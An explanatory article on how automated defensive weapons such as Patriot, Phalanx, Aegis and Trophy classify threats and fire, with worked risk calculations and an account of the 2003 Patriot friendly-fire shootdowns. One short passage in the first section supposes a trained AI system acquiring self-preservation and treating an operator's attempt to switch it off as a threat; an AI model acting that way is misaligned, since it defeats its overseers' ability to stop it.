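# Self-protection logic in automated defensive weapons and how it fails

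## What self-defence means for an automated weapon

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

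The criteria in that computer are an example of self-protection logic, the rules or trained behaviour by which a weapon system identifies a threat to itself or its unit and responds with force. Armed forces install it to protect their own troops, ships, vehicles and bases, a task called force protection. Weapons using it have also killed civilians and friendly aircrew. A mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces is called fratricide, or friendly fire.

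SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by a peace research institute in Stockholm, traces the first automatic air-defence system to American laboratories in the Second World War and reports that at least 89 countries had such systems. The operating principle has hardly changed. A radar finds and follows incoming objects, and a computer ranks them and directs the weapon. Close-in weapons such as the American Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper are fast-firing guns that protect one ship or base. Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome fire missiles and cover a much larger area. Some tanks carry a smaller system of this kind, called an active protection system, which fires at rockets and anti-tank missiles just before they strike.

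### From detection to interception

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers, and a control station from which a small crew operates both. In its field manual on air and missile defence, the U.S. Army (2020) divides the work of such a unit into a fixed sequence: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess.

The radar sends out radio signals and picks up their reflections. At this point, a detection is only an object of possible interest. As the radar records the object's successive positions, the system builds a track of its position, speed and heading. Every later step uses this track. The crew sees the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

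The track is then classified by type, such as aircraft, cruise missile or ballistic missile, and separately identified as friendly or hostile. In practice, the classification can also decide the identification. The Army manual treats ballistic missiles as generally hostile, so once the software has classified a track as one, its identification as hostile is largely settled.

The software classifies objects largely by their movement. Phalanx checks whether an object is approaching, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed is within preset limits that the crew can adjust. In 2003, Patriot also classified objects by flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a friendly radio reply.

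That reply comes from IFF, short for identification friend or foe. The air-defence unit transmits a coded question, and equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. Of the several IFF modes, coalition aircraft over Iraq in 2003 used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, and Mode 4, which is encrypted. SIPRI points out that, despite its name, IFF can only confirm friends. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but if there is no answer, the object may be an enemy or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, or the air-defence unit may not have loaded the right codes. Missiles carry no transponder, so IFF cannot distinguish a friendly jet with a dead one from an incoming missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the Iraq war and noted the same weakness in many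 earlier training exercises. Most close-in weapons have no IFF.

Commanders therefore add what the Army calls procedural identification. Friendly aircraft keep to agreed routes, heights and speeds, and air-defence units treat any track that matches these as friendly. Operators can also load the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft into the system, which then marks out the zones where it is safe to fire. Both methods depend on the plans being good and reaching the unit.

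The system next evaluates the threat by estimating where the object is heading and when it will arrive. Iron Dome predicts where a rocket will land and uses that prediction to determine whether to launch an interceptor. A close-in gun engages the most imminent threat first. The calculation is simpler when a unit is defending itself, because it only has to establish whether the track is coming towards its own position.

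Then a person or the software must decide whether to fire. The time available varies. Britain's Rapier missile system takes six seconds from detection to launch, while the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

An interceptor can sometimes be stopped after launch. Patriot's radar steers some of its missiles all the way to the target. The newer PAC-3 missile takes guidance from the ground in mid-course, then switches to its own seeker and destroys the target by colliding with it. The Army's "hold fire" order requires crews to stop missiles in flight from intercepting, if that is technically possible, while "cease fire" allows those missiles to continue. After the intercept, the crew assesses the result and may shoot again.

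### Who fires

The same chain can run with very different amounts of human involvement.

| Mode | What the machine does | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Gives warning and helps with aiming | Identifies the target and fires | No shot |
| Semi-automatic | Tracks, classifies and recommends a target | Must order the shot | No shot |
| Automatic | Tracks, classifies and fires on qualifying tracks | Can stop the shot | The weapon fires |

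A team with a shoulder-fired Stinger missile works almost manually. It receives a warning about where to look, finds the aircraft, applies its rules of engagement (the orders on when and against what a unit may use force) and pulls the trigger. Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, where it will not fire until an operator authorises the engagement, or in automatic mode, where it will fire unless an operator halts it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both modes and was written by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the system in the late 1970s.

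Engineers say that a person whose approval is required is "in the loop" and a person who can only intervene is "on the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy bases its definitions on the same distinction. Under that policy, a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

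People get distracted, misread a display, or lose contact with headquarters. In semi-automatic mode, the likely result is that the weapon doesn't fire when it should, and an enemy missile may get through. In automatic mode, the result is that it fires without anyone having decided to. This difference can shrink if operators approve whatever the computer recommends. Hawley argues that a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automatic one, whatever mode it is set to.

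Units can change modes. SIPRI assumes that close-in weapons, as a last line of defence, normally run with a person on the loop, while for Patriot and Iron Dome the choice depends on the threat and the circumstances. In either case, a commander decides to activate the system. Patriot crews can also give an "engage hold" order, which stops the system from engaging one specified track while the system stays in automatic mode.

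The word "autonomous" causes confusion here because, in Army usage, "autonomous operations" describes a unit that has lost all communication with its higher headquarters, so that its own commander takes full responsibility for firing. When the Ministry of Defence lists autonomous operation among the contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, it means that the battery had poor radio and data links, not that a machine fired alone.

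### Three things called self-protection

People use "self-protection" for a crew defending its unit, for an uncrewed machine defending its own hardware, and for an AI system acting to stay in operation. These three cases need separate treatment because their risks and the evidence about them differ so much.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was defending itself, since an anti-radiation missile flies at the radar and soldiers work nearby. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in the Iraq war but did have a self-defence role against anti-radiation missiles. The right to self-defence is very broad. The U.S. Army requires commanders at every level to take whatever action is necessary to protect their forces from air or missile attack, and a unit may shoot in self-defence even under "weapons hold", the most restrictive firing status. Warships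 defending themselves and tanks with a crew inside belong in the same category. The recorded deaths come from this kind of self-protection, in which people believed, or a machine indicated, that their own unit was under attack.

Risk to bystanders is harder to justify when an active protection system defends an uncrewed vehicle than when it defends a tank crew, because only equipment is at stake. Public information is limited, but SIPRI cites published details suggesting that Israel's Trophy system, when mounted on an uncrewed vehicle, shuts down if it loses contact with the remote operator. US policy on defending uncrewed vehicles has become more permissive. In 2012 the Department of Defense allowed supervised autonomous weapons for the local defence of manned installations and manned platforms. The 2023 revision of that directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, also exempts supervised weapons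 that protect uncrewed vehicles from a special senior review, provided they target equipment and not people, as Breaking Defense reported.

SIPRI found 42 military systems with functions for managing some aspect of their own operation or survival without using force. These functions were recharging, refuelling and detecting faults, while self-repair was still experimental. SIPRI counted them separately from targeting functions, and humans remotely controlled or supervised all the systems that had them.

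Self-preservation in a trained AI system means behaviour that keeps the system running, undamaged or unmodified. So far it is known only from theory and laboratory work, not from any fielded weapon. Engineers wrote the criteria Patriot uses to identify an anti-radiation missile, and those criteria have no bearing on whether the crew may switch the radar off. A trained system, by contrast, could acquire a tendency to protect itself that nobody specified, and it could respond to an operator's attempt to switch it off as a threat.

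### Why defence counts as the easy case

Even organisations that campaign for limits on autonomous weapons have worried less about defensive ones. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace group PAX, notes that air defences such as Goalkeeper and Phalanx raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* describes older sensor-triggered weapons as mostly defensive, often fixed in place beside their operators, and limited to set types of target.

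The strongest argument for automating these weapons is that people react too slowly. According to a US congressional report cited by SIPRI, a tank protection system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away. A system that reacts in half a millisecond can stop one launched from 10 metres. No person can approve a shot that quickly, and all 17 models in SIPRI's data go from detection to firing by themselves. Hawley, who is otherwise critical of how the Army used Patriot's automation, accepts that the number of missiles can also be a problem, because a mass ballistic missile attack could overwhelm operators who had to take part in each engagement.

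Defence also requires less of the software. An attacking weapon has to find a target and establish that it is lawful, which may depend on who is there and what they are doing. A ship's close-in gun protects a known object, the ship, so it can rely on geometry and does not fire at anything that will miss the ship.

Finally, the targets are mostly missiles, with nobody aboard. If the gun fires at a decoy or a stray reflection, the navy usually loses only some ammunition. Several limits on use follow this reasoning. The 2012 US directive excluded people as targets. The Aegis combat system on US warships can also conduct offensive missions, but its fully automatic mode is reserved for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. At sea, Phalanx may fire at fast attack boats as well as missiles, but its land-based version engages only incoming projectiles. SIPRI attributes this difference mainly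 to the greater risk of hitting the wrong thing on land.

These are good arguments, but they assume that the classification is right. The Patriot crew in 2003 had very little time and knew exactly what they were protecting, but the object on their screen was an aircraft with two men in it. The time pressure that justifies automation also makes it hard to check the classification.

How often the label is wrong depends heavily on what else is in the sky. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that they had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks near-complete automation was reasonable for Safeguard, given its mission and the very high tolerance for risk in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, in more crowded and ambiguous airspace, where a mistaken classification is much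 more likely. Active protection systems have a comparable weakness on the ground, because many fire explosive rounds and even a correct interception can injure soldiers or civilians near the tank.

### The evidence

Boards of inquiry can reconstruct a single incident in detail from flight recorders, wreckage and witnesses, though the Defense Science Board warned that the data on the Patriot incidents were often insufficient to determine exact causes. Calculating rates requires usage records, and the numbers are small. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the 2003 war, two of them fratricides. Hawley's study of the operators drew on the boards' documents, interviews and observation of training. Such research can explain why crews trusted the machine, but it cannot prove that a better-prepared crew would have held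 fire. Manuals and directives establish what armed forces require of their crews, but crews may act differently under attack. Laboratory experiments on AI self-preservation can show how a model behaves under test conditions, but they do not establish whether a weapon in the field would do the same.

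## How the machine decides to fire

In automatic mode, a weapon fires when a track meets conditions that people wrote beforehand. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group ARI, lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among the systems that have been able to do this for decades.

Public knowledge of these conditions comes from manuals, official fact files and papers by the engineers who built the systems. These describe how a weapon is meant to behave, but in combat a crew may load different settings, or the weapon may encounter air traffic that the designers did not expect.

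### The time available

An anti-ship missile first seen at 25 km arrives in about 83 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 29 seconds if it flies at 850 metres per second.

A ship often has less time than that, because the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001), in *Integrated Ship Defense*, put the horizon for such a missile at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) and assumed that a person typically needs 15 seconds to decide whether to fire. They helped design the Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS), which links the radars and weapons of American aircraft carriers and amphibious ships.

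| First seen at | Speed | Time to impact | Time left after a 15-second decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 300 m/s | 83 s | 68 s |
| 25 km | 850 m/s | 29 s | 14 s |
| 18.5 km | 926 m/s | 20 s | 5 s |
| 9.3 km | 300 m/s | 31 s | 16 s |
| 9.3 km | 850 m/s | 11 s | None |

The third row is the engineers' own example. The last two rows use the approximate reach of Phalanx's search radar, 5 nautical miles.

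The time left also has to cover pointing the weapon and the interceptor's flight, and one shot is rarely enough. If a single engagement stops a missile with probability P_e, then M independent engagements stop it with probability

P_def = 1 − (1 − P_e)^M

and a ship survives a raid of N missiles untouched with probability (P_def)^N. Take a weapon that works 80% of the time. With one attempt at each of four missiles, the chance of stopping them all is only 41%. With three attempts at each, it is 97%. Prengaman and colleagues concluded that a ship typically needs three engagements per missile. Time spent on identifying the target therefore comes out of the later shots.

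Armed Forces Journal's *appropriate autonomy* also justifies the fully autonomous modes of Patriot and Aegis by the risk that a salvo overwhelms the operators. Both arguments are strong for salvos and supersonic missiles, but much weaker for a single subsonic missile seen at 25 km, where more than a minute remains after a person has decided. A weapon set to fire automatically for the hardest cases will also do so against the single subsonic missile unless the crew changes the setting.

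### Phalanx: speed and heading

Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun with its own radars in the same mount. In a data sheet, General Dynamics (2017) describes the gun as performing the whole sequence autonomously, from searching for a target to checking that it has been destroyed.

After the search radar has produced a track, the threat evaluation is mostly geometry. If r is the object's position relative to the ship and v is its relative velocity, the object comes closest to the ship after a time

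t = −(r · v) / |v|²

and its distance at that moment is |r + vt|. Navies call this distance the closest point of approach. For an object flying straight at the ship, it is zero. An object 5 km away whose heading is off by one degree will pass about 87 metres from the ship, and one whose heading is off by five degrees will pass about 436 metres away. With a limit of, say, 100 metres, the computer would treat the first as a threat and ignore the second. The object's speed must also fall within the preset limits. The public fact file, the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), gives no values for any of these settings.

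This calculation does not depend on who owns the object. A friendly jet flying towards the ship at the right speed passes the same test as a missile, so its safety depends on the crew knowing it is there and keeping the gun from firing.

Once an object qualifies, a second radar with a narrower beam follows it more precisely. The computer then opens fire or, in manual mode, recommends that the operator do so. The gun fires at missiles and aircraft at 4,500 rounds a minute, which would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds.

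The gun aims at the point where the target should be when the rounds arrive. Wind, vibration and small errors in the estimate can make that prediction wrong, so the radar tracks the outgoing rounds as well as the target. The computer measures the gap between the two and shifts the aim until the gap closes, a technique called closed-loop spotting. Afterwards the system assesses whether it has destroyed the target. Closed-loop spotting makes the gun accurate against whatever the evaluation step selected, including friendly aircraft and ships, which Phalanx guns have hit by accident.

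The current version also has an electro-optic sensor, which the U.S. Navy added to deal with small fast boats, helicopters and drones. Unlike a velocity estimate, an image can show what an object is. The sensor is most useful against slow targets, because someone has time to look at the image.

### Patriot: a missile defined by its flight profile

An anti-radiation missile follows a distinctive path because it has to fly towards a radar. To identify one, Patriot's computer compares each track's flight profile with stored criteria. These can be pictured as ranges of, for example, speed, height and angle of descent, with the computer labelling a track a missile if it falls inside all of them.

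The risk of mistaking an aircraft for a missile depends on how wide the ranges are. According to the Ministry of Defence, the criteria used in 2003 were very broad because they reflected the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. Some of these missiles fly higher, faster or more steeply than others, so ranges wide enough to cover them all also include flight paths that none of them would follow. Aircraft use some of those paths. A jet descending towards an airfield can briefly meet the criteria, as the Tornado did.

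Counting a missing IFF reply among the criteria for labeling a track as a missile can lead the crew to treat one broken transponder as two signs of a threat. The missing reply helps to give the track its missile label, and if the crew then checks the label by sending an IFF query, the silence seems to confirm it.

In Iraq, the label also allowed the crew to fire on a track in self-defence, so they could shoot on the basis of a judgement about the shape of its flight path.

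Hawley calls Patriot's engagement algorithms "brittle", meaning they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Fixed limits are almost bound to be brittle, since a track just inside them gets the same label as one in the middle. Hawley also says automatic mode has few "decision leverage points", places where an operator can influence the engagement logic while it runs. Studies that Hawley worked on before the Army fielded Patriot in 1984 supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft.

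### Aegis: rules loaded in advance

Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, has a radar that can follow more than 100 objects at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). NAVSEA, the command that equips the Navy's ships, says that operators normally select the weapon, but Aegis automates critical tasks when speed is essential.

The automation follows what the Navy calls doctrine, which here means conditions loaded into the computer before an attack. A Navy specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, refers to people entering doctrine by hand to select and adjust the system's automatic reactions.

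The Navy's short public descriptions of Aegis do not give its firing conditions. SSDS does a similar job on ships without Aegis, and Prengaman and colleagues published an example of one of its rules. The rule's main entries for a short-range missile and for the Phalanx gun are as follows.

| Condition | Missile | Phalanx gun |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the track | Unknown | Unknown |
| Source of the track | Radar | Radar |
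| Invalid replies to encrypted IFF | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum speed | 500 knots | 500 knots |
| Altitude and closest approach | Left open | Left open |
| Track quality required | Normal | Sensitive |
| Response | Fires automatically, up to two missiles | Fires automatically |

This rule covers tracks labelled "unknown", so nobody has to identify a track as hostile. The minimum speed of 500 knots (257 metres per second) excludes helicopters and propeller aircraft, but not a fast military jet or an airliner with a strong tailwind. Officers could narrow the rule by filling in the open fields. They can also assign different rules to different sectors around the ship, so a captain could set stricter conditions for firing towards a coast with busy airports than towards the open sea. The example shows what the software can accept and is not a record of what any ship loaded.

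"Track quality" is a score for how likely a tracked object is to be real. Radars at sea pick up reflections from waves and land, and a computer can combine these into a false track. SSDS calculates the score as the base-10 logarithm of the expected number of hours between false tracks. If one false track of a given kind is expected every 24 hours, a track of that kind scores 1.38. The score rises with each further radar contact that fits the track and falls with each miss.

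Thomas, Bailey and colleagues (2001), in *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration*, give the probability that a stray reflection will fit by chance as

P_fa = 1 − (1 − A/G)^N

where A is the size of the window in which the computer expects the next contact, G is the size of the whole region, and N is the number of contacts in that region per scan. Suppose that the window is one ten-thousandth of the region and that there are 100 contacts. P_fa is then about 0.01, so each contact that fits makes a chance track about a hundred times rarer. Two of them would stretch the interval between false tracks from one day to roughly 27 years. This is the scale the designers had in mind, since Thomas and colleagues require false automatic engagements to be "many, many years" apart.

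An ordinary surveillance system may wait for four contacts in seven opportunities before it reports a track. SSDS can report one after a single contact if the object is very threatening, meaning that it is approaching fast and is only a short time away. The track must still reach the required quality before SSDS fires automatically.

The more harm an error could do, the less often the designers allow it. Prengaman and colleagues accept one false alert to the operators every 24 hours. The system may wrongly recommend an engagement once in x hours, where x is classified. It may automatically fire the gun in error only once in 10x hours, and a missile only once in 100x hours.

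The computer's permitted error rate is 10 to 100 times as high in semi-automatic mode as in automatic mode, on the assumption that a person will catch the mistakes. If operators approved every recommendation, semi-automatic mode would produce more false shots than automatic mode.

These figures are design targets. SSDS operated fully automatically against supersonic targets on an uncrewed test ship, but Prengaman and colleagues acknowledge that live firings were rare and too expensive to repeat often enough to measure the ship's chance of survival precisely. Much of the evidence on false actions came from running the system without launching anything.

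The score also has a narrower meaning than its name suggests. Prengaman and colleagues distinguish tracks of things that do not exist from tracks of real objects that pose no threat, such as allied aircraft. More radar contacts help with the first problem but not the second, because a friendly jet flying towards the ship also produces a steady, high-quality track. To avoid shooting it, the system needs information about identity, which the engineers call especially critical near coasts, where traffic can be dense.

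### Trophy: firing beside one's own infantry

Trophy, made by the Israeli company Rafael, is an active protection system for vehicles. Its radar panels cover the area around the vehicle and detect approaching rockets and missiles. A computer calculates the projectile's path and holds fire if the projectile will miss. Otherwise a launcher turns towards the projectile and fires a burst of metal fragments that destroys it a short distance from the vehicle.

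A rocket-propelled grenade flying at 250 metres per second from 100 metres away arrives in 0.4 seconds. The crew has no time to approve each shot, so they decide in advance whether the system can fire by switching it on or off.

The risk of mistaken identity is smaller here than in air defence, since few friendly objects fly at a tank at that speed. The danger is instead to infantry, who often walk close to tanks to protect them, which puts them near the fragments and the exploding warhead. A firing rule based on the projectile's path does not protect them. Commanders can keep soldiers away from the vehicle or switch the system off when they are near, but either choice reduces the protection that tanks and infantry give each other.

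### When a shot is worth the risk

All four designs use fixed criteria, but any firing decision under uncertainty involves a trade-off between the loss from killing a friend (L_friend) and the loss from being hit (L_own). Let p be the probability that a track is hostile. Assume for simplicity that a shot always destroys its target and that a hostile object always hits if the unit holds fire.

If the unit fires, its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_friend, because firing does harm only when the track is friendly. If it holds fire, its expected loss is p × L_own. Firing is the better choice when

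p × L_own > (1 − p) × L_friend

which rearranges to

p > L_friend / (L_friend + L_own)

If losing the unit and losing a friend count equally, the threshold is 0.5, and the unit should fire only when the track is more likely hostile than not. If losing the unit counts as 20 times worse, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 0.05. If losing the friend counts as 20 times worse, the threshold rises to about 0.95.

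Any fixed firing rule implies some weighting of the losses, even if nobody chose it and the weapon's software doesn't contain this formula. For example, a rule of firing on tracks with a 20% chance of being hostile implies that losing the unit is at least four times as bad as destroying a friend. SSDS makes part of this choice explicit. In a stressful situation, officers can select the "Sensitive" setting to fire earlier, with a slightly higher chance of a false shot.

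Danger to bystanders adds a term. If every shot causes an expected loss c among people nearby, even when the target is hostile, the threshold becomes

p > (L_friend + c) / (L_friend + L_own)

When an active protection system fires at a false target, there is usually nobody there, so L_friend is close to zero and the threshold is roughly c / L_own. Suppose the expected harm to nearby infantry is a tenth of the loss of a crewed tank. The system should then fire whenever the threat is more than 10% likely to be real. If the system instead protects an uncrewed vehicle worth a tenth as much as the tank, the threshold rises to 1, and firing beside the same infantry is never worthwhile.

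### One hostile track among thousands

Knowing p is the harder part, because p depends on both the quality of the classification and the base rate, the share of all tracks that are truly hostile.

Over 30 days in Iraq in 2003, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board summarised this as a friendly-to-enemy ratio of 4,000 to 1. About 60 Patriot fire units were deployed, and several could observe the same flight. The board therefore put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, enough for even a very rare failure to cause a death.

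An illustrative calculation shows the effect. Suppose that there is one hostile track for every 4,000 friendly ones. The criteria catch 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly label 0.1% of friendly ones. On average, the system then flags 0.99 hostile tracks and 4 friendly ones, so the probability that a flagged track is hostile is

p = 0.99 / (0.99 + 4) ≈ 0.20

So about four out of five tracks the classifier flags are friendly, even though it is right at least 99% of the time for both kinds of track. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01%, the system flags only 0.4 friendly tracks on average, and p, the probability that a flagged track is hostile, rises to about 0.71.

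At p = 0.20, a unit that weighs its own loss and the friend's loss equally should hold fire. A unit that weights its own loss at 20 to 1 has a threshold of about 0.05 and should shoot, even though the track is 80% likely to be friendly. That decision follows from its assumptions. The equal-weight unit should fire on a flagged track only if the false-alarm rate is below about 1 in 4,000. For a unit that counts the friend's loss 20 times as much as its own, the rate must be below about 1 in 81,000.

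Real rates are harder to estimate. The board's ratio compares sorties with missile engagements across a whole theatre, and a single battery may face a very different mix. Patriot shot at friendly aircraft twice in those 41,000 sorties, a rate of about 0.005%, but that figure excludes any wrong labels that didn't lead to a shot.

The same classifier's warnings would be far more trustworthy in a mass missile attack. With equal numbers of hostile and friendly tracks and the original 0.1% false-alarm rate, p would be about 0.999. This supports the board's diagnosis that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq.

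### Narrower criteria, a second sensor or a delay

Narrower criteria reduce false alarms but may miss some real threats. Suppose tighter ranges cut the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% and the detection rate from 99% to 90%. The table shows the average loss for each hostile track and the 4,000 friendly tracks around it, counting the loss of one friendly as 1 and the loss of the unit itself as 20. It assumes the unit fires on every flagged track.

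| Criteria | Loss from missed threats | Loss from killing friends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Narrow | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Broad, plus an independent second sensor | 1.2 | 0.04 | 1.2 |

The narrow criteria do better here even though the unit's logic weights its own survival 20 times as heavily as a friend's, and they would do better at any weighting below 40 to 1. The firing threshold only determines whether to shoot given the label on the screen, so a shot can meet the threshold even when the criteria for assigning that label are badly chosen.

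For Patriot, the Ministry of Defence reported that the board of inquiry wanted much tighter criteria based on the known threat from Iraq. If the criteria leave out missiles that the enemy does not own, the system should miss few real threats. This depends on accurate intelligence, though, and the system may miss a missile that the enemy was not expected to have.

The last row of the table assumes a second sensor that confirms 95% of hostile tracks and wrongly confirms 1% of friendly ones. If the unit fires only when both sensors agree, p rises to about 0.96, provided their errors are independent. A second radar that measures the same flight path would probably misclassify the same descending jet, and p would then stay near 0.20. A camera or a working IFF system provides a different kind of information.

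How the system combines its sensors matters as much as how many it has. SSDS uses several sensors partly to avoid missing threats. If two sensors each independently detect a missile 95% of the time and either one is enough, the pair detects it 99.75% of the time. But accepting a detection from either sensor also means accepting the false alarms of both. Requiring both to agree better protects friendly forces but misses more missiles. Prengaman and colleagues add up the evidence from all sensors and allow each action once the evidence reaches the level set for it. Launching missiles requires the most evidence.

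Later Patriot software was intended to improve combat identification, support a newer IFF mode and reduce false tracks. In a 2018 report, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, judged the system's overall effectiveness comparable to or better than before. It also found new problems in how operators and equipment worked together, so the crew would not necessarily make better decisions even with better data.

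A delay before firing helps the system tell an aircraft from an anti-radiation missile, because the missile keeps heading for the radar while an aircraft on its way to an airfield will eventually turn or level off. Patriot updates its classification as the flight path changes, and the Ministry of Defence concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited.

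Whether a unit should wait before firing depends on how many shots it has left. Suppose a flagged track has a 20% chance of being a real missile, the unit counts its own loss as 20 times worse than shooting down a friendly aircraft, and each interceptor works 80% of the time. If waiting uses up one of three possible shots but lets the unit identify half of the friendly aircraft, the chance that a real missile gets through rises from 0.8% to 4%. That adds about 0.13 to the expected loss, but sparing friendly aircraft reduces it by 0.4, so the unit should wait. If there is time for only one shot and waiting forfeits it, the added loss is 3.2, and the unit should fire at once.

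## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Between 23 March and 2 April 2003, American Patriot batteries in the Iraq war shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three aircrew. In the same period, an American fighter fired on a Patriot radar. British and American boards of inquiry investigated the shootdowns. The Defense Science Board then reviewed all three incidents, but the Pentagon has released only a short summary of its report.

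The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's only roles in the 2003 war were to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles and to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Crews therefore had no assigned reason to shoot at a track that the computer labelled as an aircraft, even an unidentified one. Both aircraft that Patriot destroyed appeared on the crews' screens as missiles. The Tornado was labelled as an anti-radiation missile, which the crew could shoot at in self-defence, and the F/A-18 was labelled as a ballistic missile, which Patriot's main task was to stop.

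### The Tornado

ZG710 was the second of two Tornados returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It was making a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives towards the runway (McCarthy, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, MIT thesis, 2013). The Patriot battery was near Camp Doha, also in Kuwait, and its crew was watching for ballistic missiles.

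According to the Ministry of Defence, the Tornado's flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as the aircraft began its descent, and a symbol on the screen showed a missile coming directly at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an IFF query and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and they launched an interceptor. It hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 metres) and killed both men aboard instantly. The Ministry says the Patriot crew had complied with the rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles.

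An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, reports that three minutes passed between the aircraft's first classification as a missile and its destruction, and that the crew had about one minute of that time to decide. The three minutes also included tracking, a repeated IFF query and the interceptor's flight. Neither The Cove nor the Ministry of Defence breaks the interval down further, so it is unclear how much of their minute the crew used.

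The British board thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited. A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 15 km in a minute, far enough for a turn or a change in descent to show up. But the crew believed that a missile was heading for their radar, so waiting would have meant risking a hit.

The board listed eight contributory factors and did not rank them. Several concern the battery:

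- **Classification criteria.** These were the broad worldwide criteria described earlier.
- **Rules of engagement.** The rules were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing in self-defence at a friendly aircraft with a missile label.
- **Firing doctrine and training.** Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised against generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's own weapons or to recognising false alarms.
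- **Autonomous operation.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.
- **IFF procedures.** The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for unencrypted Mode 1.

The missing communications equipment made several of the other problems worse. McCarthy explains that a data link would normally have delivered the Mode 1 codes. Without it, the crew had to get them elsewhere and type them in. The crew could also have entered narrower missile criteria by hand, but headquarters sent no instruction over the relay to do so. The relay was too slow for the crew to check a track with headquarters in the minute available. McCarthy worked mainly from the published British and American summaries, so the thesis adds an analysis of the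 command structure but little new evidence about that night.

The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. According to The Cove, the other Tornado in the pair had a working IFF. A crew with the wider picture might therefore have noticed that the supposed missile was flying with a friendly jet.

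The remaining factors concern the aircraft and its route planning. Ground crew tested the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before the engines started, and it passed. A British Rapier missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault. Even so, the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered a single IFF query during its mission. It ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the equipment off, by accident or on purpose. The most likely cause was a power supply failure of a kind that the cockpit might not display.

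The air force had procedures for flying with a failed IFF, but the crew could only use them if they knew about the failure. The board also called the instructions misleading. ZG710 followed the published heights and speeds for its return, but the planners who wrote them had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

The board concluded that the missing Mode 1 codes increased the probability of the accident, but loading them probably would not have saved this aircraft. If a power failure had shut down the Tornado's whole IFF set, it would not have answered in Mode 1 either. A second code helps only if the fault is confined to the encrypted mode. That protection was still worth having, since an Army briefing on friendly fire rated electronic identification as having "low reliability", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*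 (2003).

US Central Command, which had overall command of the war, gave a simpler explanation, blaming the aircraft's transponder for the misidentification. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within existing procedures and rules (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). It found no negligence, and nobody was charged or disciplined.

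The British board agreed that a working IFF would have prevented both the missile label and the shot by sending a Mode 4 reply. But some transponders will always fail over tens of thousands of flights. If an air-defence system may kill a crew whenever this happens during a steep descent, the system is also at fault, and the British list of causes is the more useful one for preventing another accident. The head of the RAF's Strike Command, who reviewed the findings, still asked for a controller to test every aircraft's IFF after take-off and for a cockpit warning for every way the equipment could fail.

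### The F-16 and the Patriot radar

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to a Central Command statement carried in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Dewitte's *U.S. F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery in friendly fire incident* (2003) identified the aircraft as an F-16CJ and the weapon as a HARM, the standard American anti-radiation missile.

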